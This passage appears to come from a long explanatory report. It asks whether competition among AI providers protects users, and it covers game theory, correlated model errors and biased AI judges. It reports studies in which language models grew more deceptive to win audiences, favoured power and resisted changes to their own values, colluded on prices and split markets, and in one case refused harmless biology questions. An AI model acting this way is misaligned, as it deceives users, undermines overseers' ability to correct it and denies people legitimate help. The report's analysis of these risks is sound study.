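In every test case, the user did at least as well as the theorem's lower limit, sometimes matching it exactly but usually exceeding it. Adding a second provider made a significant difference in most cases. The abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports that competition doesn't always help when the condition fails. Each test case had only a handful of situations and actions, and the simulated providers had exact information about all the utilities.

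### Many users with different aims

Real AI systems have millions of users who disagree with one another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several users, each of whom picks one provider. It compares personalised systems, which can follow a different conversation rule for each user, with anonymous ones, which follow the same rule for everyone. A chatbot that remembers its users is personalised, while a model that anyone can download is anonymous.

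#### Why anonymous systems may stay silent

Suppose two rival firms, A and B, are deciding where to drill for oil. Only one of 100 possible sites has oil, and both AI providers can identify that site. A firm gets 1 if it finds the oil, 0.05 if it doesn't drill, and nothing if it drills a dry well. Provider 1 gets 1 if firm A finds the oil and 2 if firm B doesn't drill. Provider 2 gets 1 if firm B finds the oil and 2 if firm A doesn't drill.

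If the systems are anonymous, a provider that tells one firm the site also tells the other. When neither provider reveals anything, neither firm drills, because a guess is worth only 0.01 and not drilling is worth 0.05. Each provider then gets 2. If provider 1 revealed the site, both firms would drill there and provider 1 would get only 1. Provider 2 faces the same choice, so it is an equilibrium for both providers to reveal nothing.

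With personalised systems, provider 1 can tell only firm A about the oil, and provider 2 can tell only firm B. Both firms then find it. Each provider gets 1 instead of 2, but neither can gain by going back to silence on its own, since the other would still tell its favoured firm.

Personalisation can also make people easier to mislead, because a single provider can tailor what it tells each user to get the action it wants. In this setting, personalisation protects users only because a rival can make each of them a better offer.

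#### A weak condition and a strong one

Market alignment has two forms when there are several users:

- The weak form requires each provider's utility to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Each user's utility must then be close to some weighted combination of the parts that concern her.
- The strong form requires each provider's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the users' own utilities. Every user must also have a positive weight with at least one provider.

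The drilling example satisfies the weak form but not the strong one, because provider 1 gains when firm B fails to find the oil. With personalised systems, the weak form is enough to guarantee every user nearly as much as an aligned provider could give her. With anonymous systems, this guarantee requires the strong form and a rule that is best for all users at once, such as revealing everything. If conversations are long enough, an anonymous system can also begin by asking who the user is and then treat her accordingly. Collina and colleagues show that users have no reason to lie about who they are.

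The guarantee for anonymous systems is weaker for people whom no provider cares much about. A user may lose up to 2ε/λ, where ε is the error and λ is the largest weight that any provider gives her. If ε is 0.01, she loses at most 0.04 when λ is 0.5, but she has no guarantee when λ is 0.01.

A new user can also make an anonymous system worse for existing users. Suppose a provider has been honest with a user who gets 1 for acting correctly and two-thirds for not acting. A second user joins, and the provider strongly prefers that she doesn't act. The provider then stops revealing information to either user, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to two-thirds. With personalised systems, the original users keep their guarantee whoever joins.

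These results also cover providers who know different things. The benchmark is then an aligned provider with only the information that all the relevant providers share. If only one provider has read a set of medical records, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will benefit from them.

#### How the conditions fare on survey data

To test both forms, Collina and colleagues went back to OpinionQA, this time treating demographic groups as the users. Adding models again improved the fit for the weak form. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. The error for the strong form was 30 to 40 percent larger than for the weak form.

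The best single model gave its least-favoured group a weight λ of only about one-seventh. At that weight, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst single model gave its least-favoured group a weight of less than 1 in 10,000. Adding one or two models greatly raised the lowest weights, because different models matched different groups. The measured errors are averages, which can only understate the worst-case errors used in the theorems.

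### Testing the premises

#### Commitment

The proof relies on the assumption that providers cannot change how their systems behave once the user has responded. Collina and colleagues defend this by pointing out that current models have fixed weights, which are expensive to train. They accept that the assumption will fit less well as AI agents remember more and adapt over time. Models of cheap talk may then be more relevant, and their results are less favourable to the user.

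Even a system with fixed weights may behave better during a trial than afterwards. A user who picks a provider after a trial would then be comparing providers on behaviour that does not last.

#### A user who makes the best of every answer

The user in the main theorem knows how each system behaves and draws the right conclusion from everything it tells her. Collina and colleagues see this assumption as a weakness and want protocols that don't depend on "computationally implausible behavior". Systems rewarded for winning over people less careful than this user may become less honest.

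*Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) reports on language models that competed for simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent increase in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5 percent increase in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

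These results don't contradict the theorem, because the models were competing to be chosen and the audiences could be fooled. But in the market for AI systems, providers also compete to be chosen and users can also be fooled. If a user can't tell honest advice from persuasive advice, no provider has a reason to switch to honest advice.

#### Providers with fixed aims

The theorem also assumes that each provider knows what it wants the user to do and designs its system to achieve that, given what its rivals are doing. The paper acknowledges that finding an equilibrium of this game is computationally hard even in simpler settings, so there is little reason to expect companies to reach one exactly.

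Collina and colleagues suggest two main reasons why market alignment might hold, and the first fits this assumption better than the second. In the first, the bias comes from commercial interests, as with the drug companies, so providers have aims and can pursue them. In the second, every developer tries to build an aligned system but errs in a different direction. Averaging might then cancel the errors, but it's less clear who would be competing. A system with an accidental bias can't usually retrain itself when a rival becomes more honest, and its developer has no wish to promote the bias.

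The authors answer that AI systems may eventually train other AI systems and pursue their own aims in doing so. Until then, accidental biases are closer to the case of the prosecutor and the lawyer who ignored each other, where a perfect balance of biases didn't help the judge.

### Advice and drafts

In both papers, the user can take any action, and providers influence only what she knows. A chooser who can only accept or reject drafts is in a weaker position. If the user already knows that her ideal is 1, she can do 1 even if all her advisers want 3. A chooser who knows that her ideal is 1 still gets 2 from proposers at 3, because she can't write the draft herself. Good advice protects her from accepting a draft worse than the fallback, but it doesn't improve the drafts she is offered.

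The proof also works when several proposers each write a draft and the chooser accepts the best one. If her outcome is more than 2ε worse than it would have been with an aligned proposer's draft, at least one proposer would gain by writing that draft instead, and she would accept it. Market alignment therefore gives her the same guarantee as a user who picks one provider.

For this to work, every proposer must be able to write that draft, and the chooser must recognise that it is better. When good drafts take effort, a proposer may decide not to write one, even if he would like the result. The draft must also have the same effect whoever wrote it. That is true of a bill or a budget, but an AI system that drafts a plan may also carry it out. Two identical plans could then lead to different results, so the chooser would have to compare the systems as well as the plans.

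## How alike the preferences of different AI systems are

Market alignment protects a user when the AI providers' biases fall on different sides of her preferences, so its protection depends on how alike real AI systems are.

Several studies since 2025 have found that AI systems make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce, and that the most capable systems do so most often. More limited evidence about their preferences suggests that they agree on many broad questions and disagree on many close ones.

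### Mistakes, preferences and strategies

Suppose a town asks several AI systems to draft a flood-defence plan. The systems could be alike in different ways:

- They have correlated errors if they all underestimate how high the river will rise.
- They have correlated preferences if they all care more about wildlife, relative to cost, than the town does.
- They have correlated strategies if they all respond to the competition in the same way, for instance by offering little at first and waiting to see what the others do.

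Correlated errors make comparing drafts misleading, because the council would see the same wrong flood level in every draft and take it as confirmed. Correlated preferences stop proposers from outbidding each other. In the line game, for example, two proposers who both wanted 3 each wrote 2. Correlated strategies can have the same effect even when the systems want different things.

AI systems can make similar errors but have different preferences, or the reverse. Two systems that learned from the same faulty river data, for example, may still prefer opposite plans. Preferences matter most for a chooser who can only accept or reject drafts. But most of the evidence is about errors, which are far easier to measure because researchers can check an answer against the truth.

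Separately developed systems could become alike for several reasons:

- Developers train on much of the same text. This could give their systems the same false beliefs and the same values.
- Developers train on one another's outputs, either on purpose or because the web now contains so much text written by AI.
- Developers reward similar answers. Their guidelines all ask for help without harm, and the people who rate answers may have similar tastes.
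- Developers have similar commercial interests. Rival drug companies want doctors to prescribe different drugs, so their biases can cancel. But every AI company gains when people rely more on AI, and a bias in that direction wouldn't cancel.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The smaller model got some test questions right that the larger model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the larger model was trained on the smaller model's answers instead, it got 42 percent of these questions right. It had picked up some of the smaller model's abilities, and it could presumably pick up mistakes in the same way.

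### A common bias

A simple model shows how much a shared bias matters. Let b be the distance on the policy line between a system's ideal and the chooser's. For system i,

$$b_i=c+e_i$$

where c is the common bias, the part of the divergence that all the systems share, and e is a part that varies independently from system to system. Suppose e follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and measure c in standard deviations of e.

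With no common bias, each system is equally likely to be on either side of the chooser. Five systems are all on the same side 2 times in 32, so 94 percent of the time they bracket her, with at least one on each side. If the common bias is one standard deviation, each system has an 84 percent chance of being above her. All five are then above her 42 percent of the time, and the chance of bracketing her falls to 58 percent. If the common bias is two standard deviations, that chance falls to 11 percent.

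More systems help, but a large common bias overwhelms them:

| Number of systems | No common bias | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 21% | 1% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% | 13% |

To have a 95 percent chance that the systems' preferences fall on both sides of its own, the chooser needs 6 systems if they share no bias, 18 if they share a bias of one standard deviation, 131 if the bias is two standard deviations, and about 2,200 if it is three.

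If the systems all have ideals on the same side of hers, she can still get the ideal of the nearest one, as she did when rivals at 1.4 and 3 gave her 1.4. With five systems, careful reading and drafts that cost nothing, the outcome is on average about 0.2 standard deviations from her ideal when the common bias is one, and about 0.9 when it is two.

The common bias depends on the user as well as on the systems. Suppose the ideals of five AI systems are spread around some average view. The common bias is zero for a user who holds that view, but two standard deviations for a user who is that far from it, and the systems have ideals on both sides of hers only 11 percent of the time. Competition can therefore protect people with typical views while doing little for people with unusual ones. This fits the survey data in which language models were worst at matching the views of very conservative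 Americans.

Researchers usually report the correlation between systems rather than the size of their common bias. The model relates the two if the common part of the bias also varies from one issue to the next. When it varies as much as the independent part, any two systems' biases have a correlation of 0.5, and the chooser's ideal is like one more draw from the distribution that the systems come from. With five systems there are six draws, and hers is the lowest or highest a third of the time, so there are systems on both sides of her ideal on two-thirds of issues. With a correlation of 0.8, this is true on only 42 percent of issues.

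#### Several issues at once

A draft usually settles more than one issue, and the systems must then surround the chooser rather than just bracket her on each issue separately. A theorem that the mathematician J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 gives the chance of this when there is no common bias. For N systems and d independent issues, it is

$$1-\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Five systems surround her 94 percent of the time on one issue, 69 percent on two, 31 percent on three and 6 percent on four. They can't surround her on five or more. She needs twice as many systems as issues for an even chance of being surrounded, so she would need 40 systems for a draft that settles 20 unrelated issues.

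A bias that the systems share on one issue limits the chance that their positions surround hers across the whole draft. If five systems fall on both sides of her position on that issue only 11 percent of the time, they can surround her on the whole draft at most 11 percent of the time, however much they vary on other issues.

### How many independent systems would be enough

Collina and colleagues prove that a large enough number of independent attempts at alignment satisfies their condition. They assume that every developer tries to build a system with the user's own utility function and misses at random. For any action and any set of facts, a system may value the action too highly or too little, but the systems are right on average and their errors are independent of one another.

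Let m be the number of action-state pairs, meaning combinations of an action and a possible set of facts. The simple average of k systems then satisfies market alignment with error ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

$$k>\frac{\ln(2m)-\ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. For any one pair, the average of many independent numbers between 0 and 1 is unlikely to be far from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, puts the chance of missing by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2kε²).
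2. The condition fails if the average misses on any of the m pairs. The chance of this is at most m times as large.
3. Setting that chance below δ and solving for k gives the formula.

Four actions and five sets of facts make 20 pairs. For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 334.2, which rounds up to 335 systems. Ten times as many pairs would raise this only to 450, but halving the error to 0.05 would raise it to 1,337.

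These numbers are sufficient, but fewer systems may be enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for systems whose values jump all the way between 0 and 1. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a rough calculation gives about 37 systems instead of 335. Market alignment also allows unequal weights, which can do better than a simple average, as they did with the reworded personas.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the number. A shared preference for particular actions doesn't average out. If every system overrates one action by 0.15, the simple average of a million systems also overrates it by 0.15. An error that raised all actions equally would be harmless, because the constant in the market alignment condition would absorb it.

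### Shared mistakes

One leaderboard on HuggingFace, a website that hosts AI models, lists more than 2,000 models, which would be more than enough for the independence result if they were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they are, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on this leaderboard and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford.

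Good models agree with one another partly because they are right. To exclude this, the researchers took each pair of models, looked only at the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Pairs giving the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, the models agreed about as often as if they had copied 40 percent of their errors from each other and guessed the rest. On HuggingFace, the equivalent share of copied errors was a third.

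Models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average models. Some of this may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key can cause several good models to be marked wrong for the same answer.

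Company names are also a poor guide to which systems are independent. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

#### Errors on a matter of judgement

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs by hand. This comparison is closer to the common-bias model because it measures how far each system departs from a person's judgement. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these departures correlated at about 0.65. With that correlation, five systems' scores would bracket the person's in about 56 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent if the departures were independent. The true percentage may be higher, because a careless human rating would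 look like an error that all the models share.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20 percent received none, which is what five or six firms with unrelated rankings would produce. Some of these applicants may really have been unsuitable. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm had far fewer chances of another firm correcting the mistake than the number of firms suggests.

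#### More capable systems are more alike

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own measure of similarity, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and would give the same wrong answer a little over 1 percent of the time, so chance agreement is about 65 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero would mean they are no more alike than independent models. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

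The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as one would expect if similar feedback makes systems more alike, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

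All these models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the much stronger systems that people use now should share more of their mistakes.

### AI judges and the systems they resemble

Goel and colleagues found that a chooser who asks an AI system to compare drafts can't ensure an impartial judge just by picking one from a developer with no draft in the contest. They had 9 models judge 39 others' answers to exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

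Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent, even though the small Qwen model scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

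Kim and colleagues identify a simple way for this to happen. In their tests, a judge compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

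A draft that repeats an AI judge's mistake can beat one that corrects it, so a proposer may gain by resembling the judge. This is a serious weakness for anyone who uses an AI as a gatekeeper. But these tests all used questions with right answers, so they don't show that an AI judge also favours drafts that reflect its values.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Drafts rarely have a single right answer, so some researchers have compared what AI systems write when many answers would do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched, with a score of 1 for identical lists.

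Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to describe a phone case. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about 8 different models on average. The researchers suggest shared data or training on AI-written text as possible causes but didn't test either.

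Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity between answers to unrelated requests is too low a baseline, because two answers to the same request will share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. Using the original data, they found that two answers that gave different ideas for the same request still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Of these pairs, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

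They also collected new answers from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in about 80 percent of answers and to a sculptor, the next most common choice, in 18 percent. Some answers contained several comparisons. The newer models therefore still favoured the same comparison, but they produced more alternatives than the original study's description suggested.

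The river is also an old human metaphor, so the models may only be repeating what people would write. Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett made this comparison on creative tasks and found that language models' answers were much more alike than people's.

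A chooser can get somewhat more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most language models would say, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Similar first drafts from two companies' models are therefore weak evidence that no other good plan exists.

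### Similar rankings of outcomes

Two systems can write similar text and still have different preferences, so the most relevant studies are those that measure preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any preference for the option listed first. They then used the choices to estimate how much each model valued every outcome.

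The larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The larger models' preferences were also more alike, even across companies. The researchers think overlapping training data is the likely reason, but they didn't test this by changing the data.

Similarity between AI systems' preferences doesn't by itself show a common bias. Two systems that matched a user's preferences perfectly would also match each other, and much of the agreement may be about outcomes that nearly everyone ranks the same way. The effect of competition depends on whether the systems' preferences differ from the user's in the same direction, which an overall similarity score doesn't measure.

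The study's political results are more relevant here. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the method with 150 proposals for US policy, on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. They compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages, whose views they simulated with another language model. Most AI models formed a tight cluster on the left. Nearly all of them would be to the left of a right-wing user. A user inside the cluster might have systems on both sides of her, but she would gain little from making them compete because they are all close to her already.

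### Where developers differ

Rankings of 500 very different outcomes may hide disagreement about close calls. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

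Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them.

Models from different developers differed clearly on most values. Claude models gave priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. The pattern was more mixed on business effectiveness, personal wellbeing and social justice.

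Models from the same company also disagreed. OpenAI publishes detailed guidelines for its models, yet its five models strongly disagreed with one another in about 26,000 scenarios. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another the market. Similar guidelines don't guarantee similar preferences, partly because guidelines leave room for interpretation. When three models from different companies judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's guidelines, any two of them agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time.

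These results are encouraging for competition, but the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke disagreement, so the counts are weak evidence of how often systems differ on ordinary requests. Some of the differences also came from refusals rather than from views about what should happen. For example, one Claude model refused harmless biology questions because a separate safety filter blocked them.

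There are also few developers. If each of the four had one independent system with no common bias, the systems would bracket a chooser on a single issue 88 percent of the time, but would surround her on two issues only half of the time and on three issues only 13 percent of the time. Disagreements among developers can therefore protect her on one contested question without protecting her on a whole plan.

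### Clauses about AI systems' own powers

Systems that disagree about ordinary policy might still agree about how much power AI systems should have. Suppose a city asks two AI systems each to draft a transport plan. One wants 2 units more road-building than the city does, and the other wants 2 units less. Each plan also sets how much the AI system running it may do without asking anyone, and both systems want 2 units more of this freedom than the city does.

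On roads, the city's preference lies within the range of the AI systems' preferences. On how much freedom an AI system should have, the city's preference lies outside that range, so no weighted average of the systems' preferences can match it. Market alignment therefore fails, and the guarantee that depends on it is of little use here.

Even so, the disagreement about roads can in theory get the city what it wants on both issues, just as a small disagreement on a second issue restored competition between two proposers with the same bias. Suppose all parties judge a plan by its straight-line distance from their ideal, and both systems have proposed the city's ideal amount of road-building with 1 unit too much freedom for the AI. The system that wants more roads can instead propose 0.7 units too much road-building and 0.7 units too much freedom. This plan wins because it is slightly closer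 to the city's ideal, and it is also 0.4 units closer to the system's own. Each system gives up some freedom for the AI to win on roads, until both propose exactly what the city wants.

This depends on how much the systems care about roads. If they want only 0.2 units more or less road-building than the city does, even the best draft that could win brings a system only about 0.01 units closer to its ideal, so the system has almost no reason to write that draft. It also depends on the city noticing the clause. If the city overlooks it, a system gains nothing by dropping it, so both plans will keep it.

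The most direct evidence on whether AI systems share such preferences also comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They labelled their outcomes by how much power each would give the AI, and checked whether models valued the outcomes with more power more highly:

- Most models moderately favoured power that doesn't rely on force. This neither grew nor shrank as models became more capable.
- More capable models tended strongly to oppose gaining power by force, although a few capable ones did not.
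- Models moderately favoured the spread of AI systems similar to themselves.
- Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values.

A shared preference is a problem only when it differs from what the chooser wants. Most capable systems share a preference about power gained by force, and it is one that suits people well. The results on spreading similar systems and keeping their present values are more worrying, because a clause that let people replace or retrain an AI system would conflict with both preferences.

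The evidence is still weak. The models chose between short descriptions and have since been replaced, and the researchers say the results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A model that picks one description may not write a matching clause into a city's transport plan, or make concessions on roads to keep that clause.

Such clauses could also appear even if the AI system had no preference for them. Every developer earns more if its systems do more work with less supervision, so developers that compete hard on everything else might still offer the city similar clauses.

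## Collusion among proposers

Proposers collude when they hold back from outbidding one another. They may do this by agreement, or without communicating, because each expects the others to hold back too. Proposers who would bid away their whole advantage in a single contest can often collude if they compete repeatedly, and a shared preference about the outcome usually makes this easier. In experiments, language models have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, even when the models came from different developers. People disagree about whether much more capable systems would collude reliably and whether anyone could stop them.

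### Meeting the same rival every week

If two proposers each offer the chooser 1 of 10 units, they earn 4.5 each on average, but in a single contest either would rather offer 2 and keep 8.

Now suppose they meet every week, with a new pie each time, and see each other's offers afterwards. Each offers 1 as long as the other does, but if the other ever offers more, he offers 8 from then on. A proposer who breaks this rule gains 3.5 units that week, but he then earns 1 instead of 4.5 and so loses 3.5 units every week after that.

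His choice depends on his discount factor, δ, which is the value to him now of a unit received next week. Losing 3.5 units every week, starting next week, is equivalent to losing 3.5δ/(1 − δ) now. This is at least as much as he gains by breaking the rule if δ is 0.5 or more.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there won't be another contest. A perfectly patient proposer who thinks each contest has a 10 percent chance of being the last has a discount factor of 0.9.

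The same reasoning works for n proposers and a pie of size R that they can divide as finely as they like:

1. If they all offer next to nothing, each wins one contest in n. That is worth R/n per round, or R/n divided by (1 − δ) in total.
2. A proposer who offers slightly more takes the whole of R once. Competition then leaves him with nothing.
3. He therefore holds back if R/n divided by (1 − δ) is at least R, which means

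$$\delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

To sustain collusion, two proposers need a discount factor of 0.5, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. This fits the laboratory evidence that pairs collude more than groups of three or four.

Patience makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it, because bidding competitively every week is also an equilibrium, however patient the proposers are. In theory, collusion fails if everyone knows which contest is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that one, so nobody has a reason to in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

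### Sharing a preference as well as a prize

In the line game, a small fee for the winner was enough to make two proposers with the same bias lower their proposals from 2 to the chooser's ideal of 1. The fee no longer has this effect if the proposers meet repeatedly.

Let V be the value to each proposer, in each round, of getting the biased outcome instead of the chooser's ideal. The winner also gets a fixed prize, R. A proposer who holds back gets R/n + V per round on average. If he undercuts slightly, he gets R + V once. After that, policy is at the chooser's ideal, but somebody still wins the prize each time, so he gets R/n per round. Undercutting therefore gains him R(1 − 1/n) once and costs him V in every later round. He holds back if

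$$\delta\ge\frac{R\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}{R\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)+V}$$

With two proposers, a prize of 1 and a V of 4, collusion requires a discount factor of only 0.11, compared with 0.5 for the pie. An otherwise patient proposer would collude even if each contest had only a one-in-eight chance of being followed by another.

In the line game, the fee was worth 0.1 and the biased outcome was worth 1, so a discount factor of 0.05 is enough to sustain collusion. To break up collusion between two proposers whose discount factor is 0.9, the chooser would have to offer a prize that each of them values more than 18 times as much as the bias. But if the shared preference is so weak that V is less than R/n, collusion is harder to sustain than it is over a pie, because the proposers lose little when it ends.

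Proposers who disagree on one issue can also collude on another. The two AI systems drafting a city's transport plan disagreed about roads, but both wanted more freedom for the AI that would run the system. In a single contest, their disagreement led both to propose what the city wanted. In repeated contests, both would prefer to keep proposing the city's ideal on roads with 1 unit more freedom than the city wants. A discount factor of about 0.41 is enough to sustain that arrangement, so their disagreement about roads protects the city only if they are impatient or rarely compete.

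### Proposers who reason alike

Some proposers might collude even if they met only once and couldn't communicate. Suppose that two copies of the same AI system compete for the 10 units and that each can offer either 1 or 5. The table shows what one copy earns on average:

| | Rival offers 1 | Rival offers 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It offers 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| It offers 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each copy might reason that the other runs the same program on the same problem and will reach the same answer. Either both offer 1 and earn 4.5 each, or both offer 5 and earn 2.5 each, so offering 1 is better. Even if the copies are imperfect, offering 1 is better for a proposer that thinks its rival will match its choice, whatever that choice is, with a probability above 5/7 (about 71 percent).

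This argument fails under standard game theory. Whatever the rival offers, offering 5 earns more, and one proposer can't change what the other has already written. If the two systems usually act alike, that is because they had the same training, which this week's choice can't alter. A proposer that expects its rival to offer 1 should therefore offer 5. Defenders of the first argument answer that the copy will reason the same way, and that both will then earn 2.5. An experiment could show how AI systems choose, but it can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a rational choice is.

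If the proposers can read each other's code, the objection no longer applies. Each can run a program that offers 1 if the other's program is identical and 5 otherwise. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the rival's program would then offer 5. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but as described it works only for exact copies. Systems from different developers would need a more flexible test of whether a rival can be trusted, and a good deal of information about how that rival works.

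### Language models that set prices

Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes to itself for the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the copies could not communicate.

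A firm in this market would charge 1.47 if it competed in a single round, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. The first included a warning not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices well above 1.47. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the first set and lower with the second.

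The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in 2026, using the first set of instructions. They also tested a version of the second set that told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones. These are the averages over the last 50 rounds:

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in a single round | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
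| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to protect profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Avoiding price wars seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents also responded to each other's prices, but weakly. When one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent under the first set of instructions and by a fifth of a cent under the second. This is a far milder punishment for undercutting than in the theory.

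The agents didn't respond to impatience as theory predicts either. Telling both of them to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future. Agents given this instruction mentioned worries about price wars more often than agents without it. A stronger instruction had more effect. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that cared about the long run with one told to maximise only its immediate profit, the patient agent settled at a price of 1.65, well below the collusive price of 1.80.

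Fish and colleagues also ran an auction, which is closer to rivals bidding for a chooser's acceptance. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. When a sentence in their instructions reminded the agents that low bids mean higher profits, each kept 11.5 percent of the value and the seller got 77 percent. When the sentence instead reminded them that high bids win more often, the seller got almost 99 percent.

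Language models can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms could each sell two products, and each gradually left one product to the other. Niskanen wanted antitrust-style rules for competing bureaus to prevent this. AI systems that compete to write plans for a city could do the same if one covered only housing and the other only transport, which would leave the city with just one plan on each subject.

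### Models from different developers

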